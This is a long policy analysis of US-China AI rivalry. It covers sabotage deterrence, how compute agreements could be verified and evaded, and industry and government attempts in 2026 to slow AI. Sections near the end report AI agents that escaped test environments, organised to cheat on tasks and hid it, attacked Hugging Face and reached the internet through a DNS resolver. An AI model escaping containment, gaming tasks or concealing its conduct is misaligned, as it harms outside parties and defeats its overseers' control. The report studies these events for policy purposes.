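Most of this debate is about China sabotaging the United States. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, discusses the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He considers what Washington should do if a surprise breakthrough put China close to building AGI first. The options include diplomacy, spying, hacking and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it is finished.

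*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes wants the United States to begin preparing drills. Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French site Developpez.

*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site, treats the report as proof that some Americans want to turn competition over technology into a war, although it notes that a think tank doesn't make government policy. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who thinks that attacking data centres over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless. Stokes admits that for decades American intelligence agencies haven't organised themselves to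 steal technical secrets, so they may not be ready to supply the evidence that a strike would require.

MAIM is supposed to be mutual. A threat to bomb China's data centres if it gets ahead restrains China, but it restrains the United States only if Washington accepts that China may do the same or agrees to limits of its own. If Washington does neither, sabotage becomes a way for the leader to protect its lead.

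In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AGI project. It can protect the project so well that an attack looks futile, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing the technology. He warns that the threat of retaliation is weak against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

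Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection and reassurance. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and prepare their societies for AI-related disasters. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient American AI industry and draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

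These strategies differ from MAIM on fortification. Hendrycks and Khoja see a heavily protected project as evidence of hostile intentions, while Mazarr thinks protection calms everyone because nobody can hope to gain from a first strike. They disagree because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that nobody gains dominance at any single moment. In that case, protection is mostly harmless. But if AI systems doing AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one within months, the same protection would shelter a bid for dominance. The promises not to attack that Mazarr proposes would also be hardest to keep then.

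### What the threat does to each option

A crash programme in a few enormous, badly guarded data centres is the easiest kind of project to sabotage, so MAIM works best against reckless acceleration in the open. But a racer can respond by hiding its work, spreading it over many sites or moving it underground. This would slow the racer down at first, but it would also shut out external testers and others who might notice that a system was dangerous. And a racer that thinks it is nearly finished has a reason to speed up, because, as Mazarr points out, whoever gets superintelligence before an attack may be able to prevent it.

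The threat of sabotage may be an even bigger problem for a cautious racer, whose long lead alarms its rivals. The racer needs strong security before it can safely pause, but MAIM works better if security is weak. Delaney lists "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM, because rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking have less need to bomb it. The cautious racer would also pause at a dangerous level of capability, and the pause would give rivals more time to attack.

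Sabotage could also undo safety work. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting it. A developer that found signs of deception in its model, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would have to work out whether its training had gone wrong or a foreign agent had interfered. Sabotage meant to delay the project could therefore make it more dangerous.

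In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A rival that could always steal the latest model would have less reason to destroy anything. That might avert a war, but it would end cautious racing, since the careful leader would no longer have a lead that gave it time for safety work.

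Restraint benefits most from the threat of sabotage, because a state that can sabotage its rival can still respond if it holds back and the rival races. That makes holding back less risky and gives each side a reason to keep an agreement. Only states with the skills to carry out sabotage have this protection. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a nuclear power with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models.

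### Restraint, or another contest?

Whether MAIM is worth the danger depends on what people would do with the delay from sabotage. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a long joint slowdown, or there is no sabotage and the United States builds superintelligence alone.

Suppose an American official thinks the chance of solving alignment is 50% in a race and 80% after a long slowdown, and values a future shared with China at 80% of one that America dominates. The official gives nuclear war and failed alignment a value of zero. A slowdown is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a race 0.5. If MAIM always ends in either a slowdown or a nuclear war, it is better than a race as long as the chance of war is below about 22%. But if the chance of solving alignment in a race were 70%, MAIM would be worse even with no risk of war. So people who agree on the chance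 that sabotage would cause a war can still disagree about MAIM if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

Fear of sabotage is also not enough to bring about a slowdown. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. That is plausible, but the threat also gives them a reason to hide their projects, and they may do that first. Delaney thinks the outcome depends on verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival is holding back will be tempted to race ahead in secret.

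The optimistic reader of Delaney's review expected several years of constant hacking that delayed superintelligence without stopping it, rather than a war or a treaty. That would last only while dangerous AI needed data centres too big to hide. If the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling by about two-thirds a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a state could do it in a building that nobody was watching.

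## Could an agreement to hold back be checked and enforced?

An agreement can require each side to help the other check what it is doing, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to find out without its rival's help. Each side declares its data centres, lets inspectors in and explains anything that looks odd, and the other can treat a refusal as a warning. Inspectors still have to allow for lies about how much computing power a state has and how it uses it. They also need to know whether the state's researchers have found a way to make progress with much less computing power.

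### Counting the chips

Most proposals start with chips because the largest AI systems need many thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms produce the special memory that AI chips use, TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. A factory for such chips would be even harder to hide than a data centre.

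Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Using permits, company documents and satellite pictures, it has located data centres that hold 15% of them. It looked only for large sites, and it could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner, so governments with access to sales records should do better. But those records won't cover smuggled chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

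Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look much like other buildings. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what is in it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for rogue sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous systems come to need less computing power. The eight proposals they compare pay more attention to monitoring declared sites than to finding hidden chips.

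### What the chips are doing

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips but can't see whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to find out. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States could use these now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with loyal employees. The other three are technical. Chips could record their own activity, devices could intercept the data that passes between chips, or sensors outside the chips could measure things like power use.

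In mid-2025, many of the technical tools for checking an agreement did not exist or had never been tested against a serious attempt to cheat. Relying on records built into a chip also requires both sides to trust the chip's maker, which would be difficult for China if the chip were American. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop.

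Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip ran a model or sat idle. A program that had learned only from these recordings then flagged any current that differed from them, so inspectors who use this method don't have to guess how a cheat will disguise its training. The program caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in nearly nine hours of permitted work.

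The original recordings are the weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making them, the program may learn to treat training as normal and miss later cheating. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 clean ones completely hid one kind of cheating. Kimpson also tested only one chip, with a model far smaller than the leading ones.

A single power meter for the whole building would be simpler than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that such a meter could detect large training runs from the regular rhythm in which chips work and pause, and that disguising this rhythm would be expensive. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could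 be taking place. A meter therefore seems better at detecting that a model is being trained than at showing how big it is.

An agreement could still start before these tools are ready. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off, which is easy to check.

### Progress that needs few chips

Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement that cuts the computing needed for training by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years, which is near the limit of what satellites can find, and 1,000 in about four. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

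A state that caps the size of training runs also has to restrict research into better algorithms, or the cap will allow increasingly dangerous models. A better algorithm can't be photographed, so the visible signs of this research mostly involve people, such as a group of well-known researchers who stop publishing or move to a military institute. Scher and colleagues propose interviews, employment checks, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only techniques from an approved list, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

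By one estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. That is few enough to keep track of. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team working on a completely different approach with ordinary computers might never attract attention.

AI systems that do research are a newer problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that concentrates on training, because they didn't think existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence merely by running. That assumption is weaker now that models do more of the developers' research. A data centre where AI is designing better algorithms could look just like one where it is answering customers' questions, and interviews with human researchers might not reveal the difference.

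### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

States sometimes refuse inspections even when they have no violations to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they threaten its security, and the state may then prefer an arms race.

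The conflict between inspection and security is severe with AI. An inspector who can examine a model closely may be able to copy it, and a list of data centres could be used to choose targets for an attack. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors all their code and training data before starting a medium-sized training run.

Under a 1987 compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors at the gates of missile factories could weigh large vehicles on their way out, and sometimes X-ray them, but couldn't enter the factories. Inspectors could similarly use a power meter outside a data centre. They would learn almost nothing about the model, but they would have much weaker proof than if they repeated part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Repeating the work requires the code, the data and the model. Baker and colleagues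 suggest doing this on a small group of computers that both sides have checked and can guard, so that inspectors could confirm the result without taking the model away. They list building such computers among the tasks still to be done.

Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter inspections at sensitive military sites. This might persuade generals to accept an agreement, but a government would probably hide a secret project at one of those sites.

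### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have proposed that arms control works best when inspectors can tell the weapon apart from civilian technology and the technology isn't used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely if the weapon is hard to identify, and this reveals more secrets when the technology is widespread.

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests but argue that a superintelligence project would pass them. It would need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable chips, and no part of the economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

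The first claim is only partly right. Huge data centres are easy to spot, but companies also use them to train the models they sell. An inspector can't tell from outside whether a training run will produce a new chatbot or something far more dangerous, and the developer may not know either. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be harder to spot if it could spread its training over many sites or needed much less computing. The second claim is true of superintelligence itself, but a project to build it would use the same chips, staff and earlier models as the AI industry, which many businesses already rely on.

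Vaynman and Volpe themselves are less hopeful about AI, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because those outside might lose access to valuable markets.

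Both pairs of authors want governments to create some of the distinction that the technology lacks. Katzke and Futerman suggest separating the computers that train the most advanced models from those that run military AI. A limit on the size of training runs would also help, because any run above it would be a violation and inspectors would no longer have to judge what a model was for. But the limit would also stop large models that were harmless.

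Katzke and Futerman add that checks could be "far from perfect" and still work in a trust dilemma. With their payoffs, a state needs to be only just over 11% sure that its rival will hold back. But those payoffs make being cheated (0) only slightly worse than an open race (1). If being cheated were worth −7, the state would need to be more than 50% sure, and at −71, more than 90%. Weak checks are therefore enough only for a government that thinks an open race would be nearly as bad as being cheated.

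### Two treaties from 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms control treaties within two months of each other in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down missiles, and later to one. The Biological Weapons Convention, which many other countries also joined, banned biological weapons.

The ABM Treaty had no inspectors. Each side watched the other with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This worked because missile defences need enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 the United States spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to take down the unfinished radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left after giving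 six months' notice. It held for so long partly because violations were easy to see, and partly because neither side expected its defences to stop thousands of warheads, so each had little to gain by cheating.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no way to check whether its members complied. The Soviet Union joined it while expanding a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

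A new AI data centre, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, is large and takes a long time to build, so an AI agreement could rely on satellites to find construction sites. Checking what happens inside would require people or sensors in the building, because the problem is more like Biopreparat, where the same equipment could make medicines or weapons. Biopreparat also shows that a state can keep thousands of people quiet for years, so whistleblowers may come forward too late.

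Time is the biggest difference between these cases and AI. The Soviet Union had to build its radar before it could use it, but a state that already has data centres can break an AI agreement without building anything. Western countries survived being deceived about biological weapons for almost two decades. If AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage, they might not be able to recover from being deceived even once.

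### How long would a cheat need?

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban superintelligence until it was safe to build, possibly for decades. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 had already used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, every group of more than 16 H100 chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared site. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

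Breaking this limit is much easier than building superintelligence. Suppose a dangerous system would need 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times the limit. This figure is only an assumption, because nobody knows the real one. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues use, the times would be:

| H100s, or equivalent | Time to reach the legal limit | Time to reach the assumed danger level |
|---|---|---|
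| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 chips and starts a secret project with them. Foreign intelligence agencies notice after 60 days. Asking for an explanation and getting inspectors into the site takes another week, and other governments need 30 more days to agree on a response and stop the project. They therefore stop it on day 97, 20 days before it would have finished. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds, the state finishes in 39 days, three weeks before anyone notices.

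If a breakout takes less time than detection and response combined, no penalty can deter it, because the cheat will already have won. Even if nobody cheats, a rumour may be enough to make one side abandon the agreement, because each side knows that proof would come too late. Slow detection weakened restraint in the same way in the repeated game.

Faster detection doesn't always help. A country with a million chips in declared data centres could expel the inspectors and start training openly. Everyone would know on the first day, but the country would need only 12 days to finish, and the response would still take 30. To prevent this, an agreement has to slow the breakout. One way is to connect chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Another is to limit how many chips the world makes. Scher and colleagues think destroying all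 AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but they prefer to preserve the chips so that people can keep using today's AI.

### Penalties short of force

The draft treaty would let the United States or China block inspections of its own suspicious sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council called for an inspection, but the council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Copying that rule would require a larger council, and great powers may not sign a treaty that takes away their veto.

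If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. Member states could also freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. Countries that did not join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, so joining would be the only reliable way to get more.

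These measures would put a lot of pressure on a small country but much less on the United States and China, the two that matter most. Both have vetoes in the Security Council, and each is too big for others to isolate cheaply. Sanctions can fail even against weak countries. North Korea left the main nuclear treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite years of sanctions. Sanctions also take months or years to hurt, too slow to stop a breakout that takes weeks.

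Controls built into the hardware could work much faster. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Countries could also put important data centres in a third country, which could seize them if one side broke the rules. These measures don't require an attack, but they create new dangers. A rival could use a switch during an unrelated crisis, or a hacker could trigger it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would make misuse less likely. It would also slow the response, and it would fail if the accused country's approval were needed.

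The rules for leaving the agreement raise a similar problem. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before it left, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to do either. With a million chips still running, it could reach the assumed danger level within a month.

Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement would rarely be necessary, because no informed government would want to race alone. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side would start racing too. That could be enough to deter two governments that both fear superintelligence and can detect cheating early. A government that came to see the danger as exaggerated would be much harder to deter.

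An agreement between the United States and China would also last only a limited time unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up with today's leaders within a couple of years, though it might need longer to build superintelligence. They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist, and outlined how governments could work up to it. Governments would begin with public commitments and research on verification. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs, and would agree to limits later. This would give inspectors practice before much depended on them, but each year of preparation would also leave them more chips to find.

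## What happened when AI developers and governments tried to slow down?

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major developer paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers, including Musk, called for slower progress. Their actions over the next three months are the best test so far of whether competitors that say they want to slow down can do so.

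### What led to the call

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The agents had organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and hidden it, according to *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin), an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and moved resources into safety (Heath, August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

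Anthropic then disclosed that people had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help them make biological weapons. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had done little damage only because the agents weren't very capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

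Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He thinks researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, developers no longer have to hurry in order to get systems worth studying.

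His plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who committed to it in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers get the same kind of access as employees, report incidents and check how a company trains its models | Anthropic |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them | Nobody |

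The one step Anthropic took alone lets outsiders see how fast the company is moving and whether it keeps its promises, but does not require it to slow down. This visibility would matter a great deal if the second step ever happened.

Martin says leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). AI companies' shares fell.

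President Trump opposed it from the start. Two weeks later he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that those who wanted it to slow down were trying to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His objection has some force against the second step, because the year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the probable American lead of four to nine months. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the lead, but that would be true only if China also slowed down or chip controls held it back much more than they have so far.

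### Pacing or pausing?

A pause stops development at some level of capability until a condition is met or a period ends. Pacing slows development, so every level still arrives, but safety researchers have longer to prepare for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first, and he believes that developers can make it safe.

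Martin adds that people in the industry expect somebody to build the technology eventually, so they see an indefinite pause as impractical. They hope pacing will slow development enough to get safeguards ready in time.

The first of Amodei's steps is compatible with cautious racing, because a company with embedded evaluators can still go as fast as it likes. The second would be mutual restraint among American companies, which would continue to race against China. Only the third would be mutual restraint between states, and even then both states would keep building more powerful AI. Pacing is therefore cautious racing that becomes restraint as more competitors join. It is looser than the strategy of the same name in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leader stops once it is a set distance above the safe level.

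Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That would be unilateral restraint, but it would depend on the company's beliefs, which outsiders can't check.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help Anthropic stay ahead. Karpf concludes that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, even if Amodei is sincere. But an interest in staying ahead doesn't explain why the companies trailing Anthropic agreed so quickly.

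### What the companies did

The clearest slowdown was at OpenAI, and it wasn't planned. On 20 September one of its agents was taking a test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Five days later OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in three months. It also stopped running them, though ChatGPT carried on as usual. Kahn quotes a member of staff saying the advanced models would stay off until the company had "hardened our systems further".

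OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had rebuilt its training environment as an "offline world" and had its strongest models try to break out of it. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape from protected virtual machines.

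The two pauses lasted about six weeks in total. Altman later said the second had "a real competitive cost". A company in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't be expected to pause, since its rivals could use the time to get ahead. But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop. Its agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems, including government websites, and each new incident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

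In the RAND game in Section 3, accelerating was worth 16 more to a country than being careful, before counting a danger that both countries shared. If a company in the same position also faced penalties worth more than 16 for continuing, and those penalties fell on it alone, stopping would be its best choice whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that a developer will stop when its own systems embarrass it, but not that it would stop for a danger that everyone shares.

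Anthropic may also have slowed some of its work. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training after its own models escaped from tests. The article doesn't give a source for this.

Companies kept releasing new models. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Google's run of releases therefore began within days of OpenAI's second pause. Two newer models from the companies that had called for a slowdown, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were ahead of Neon in Artificial Analysis's ranking. Amazon, which had not joined the call, released its Ergo model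 on 1 December.

The releases are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies usually finish training a model some time before they sell it. Much of what came out in October therefore reflected decisions made before Amodei's essay. A company could also slow its research without delaying a product, or do the reverse. Data from inside the companies would be better evidence, and Anthropic has begun to publish some. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if developers coordinate on the pace of development. The first set describes the company when it was not yet pacing its development, so later sets could show whether it had started.

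By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, as it had promised. Evaluators' access has limits, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed, but this part of the plan has advanced furthest.

The evidence from finance is mixed. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which spares it some pressure from shareholders to grow quickly. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. In its leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

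### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

AI developers that agree to slow down run a serious risk of breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel's promise to produce less. Safety may not be a good defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, rejecting its argument that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work.

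The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives aren't enough. Companies are generally free to lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. The legal danger is greatest for private talks in which they settle on a limit and work out how to check that everyone is keeping to it, which are the talks that two players in a trust dilemma need.

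Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before dealing with safety. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

A company that didn't really want to slow down could also use antitrust law as an excuse. But each company could take some steps without consulting anyone. It could let in outside evaluators, publish how it uses its computing power, or announce a level of capability it won't go beyond until it has met a safety standard. The developers have made some progress on the first two, and in November OpenAI made a proposal about the third.

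### A limit on capability

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity to set such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of four means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that OpenAI published at the same time.

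Each company would adopt the same limits on perplexity and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a cap on computing power, these limits would also cover progress from more efficient algorithms, because those lower perplexity too.

A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a general proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every leading developer should promise the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can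 get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan published the company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected to using loss as a limit for several reasons. He expected companies that reached the limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't cover. He also thought developers could easily game the measure, for example by leaving some material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model afterwards.

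Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, meaning they were equally good at predicting text. The newer ones were still more capable, and they improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the same is true of the leading American models, a limit that froze perplexity for two years would still allow about a year's worth of progress at the old rate, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 18 months. It could be more, because companies would move people and computing power to whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models at all.

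A limit on perplexity would therefore slow AI down without stopping it, as its supporters want. A better version would also test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and AI research. Embedded evaluators could help enforce the limit by running a company's base models on text the company had never seen.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's closest rival published its own figures. Neither company slowed down, but each now knows more about how fast the other is progressing.

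### What the governments did

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The single page also mentions outside evaluators, which supports Amodei's first step, but it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

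Trump had met President Xi the week before, and they agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The United States also announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit weapons either, and their first agreement to limit missiles came nine years later.

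The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, both governments' published accounts included an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

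Without a written text, neither side can accuse the other of breaking the agreement, and officials may disagree about what the two sides agreed to. It would also cover only the use of AI in war, not how fast anyone develops it.

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, as ABC News reports. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release was harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself was harder still. He argued that each side would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". By early December, the two governments had announced a way to talk about accidents but had not published an agreement on any of the three.

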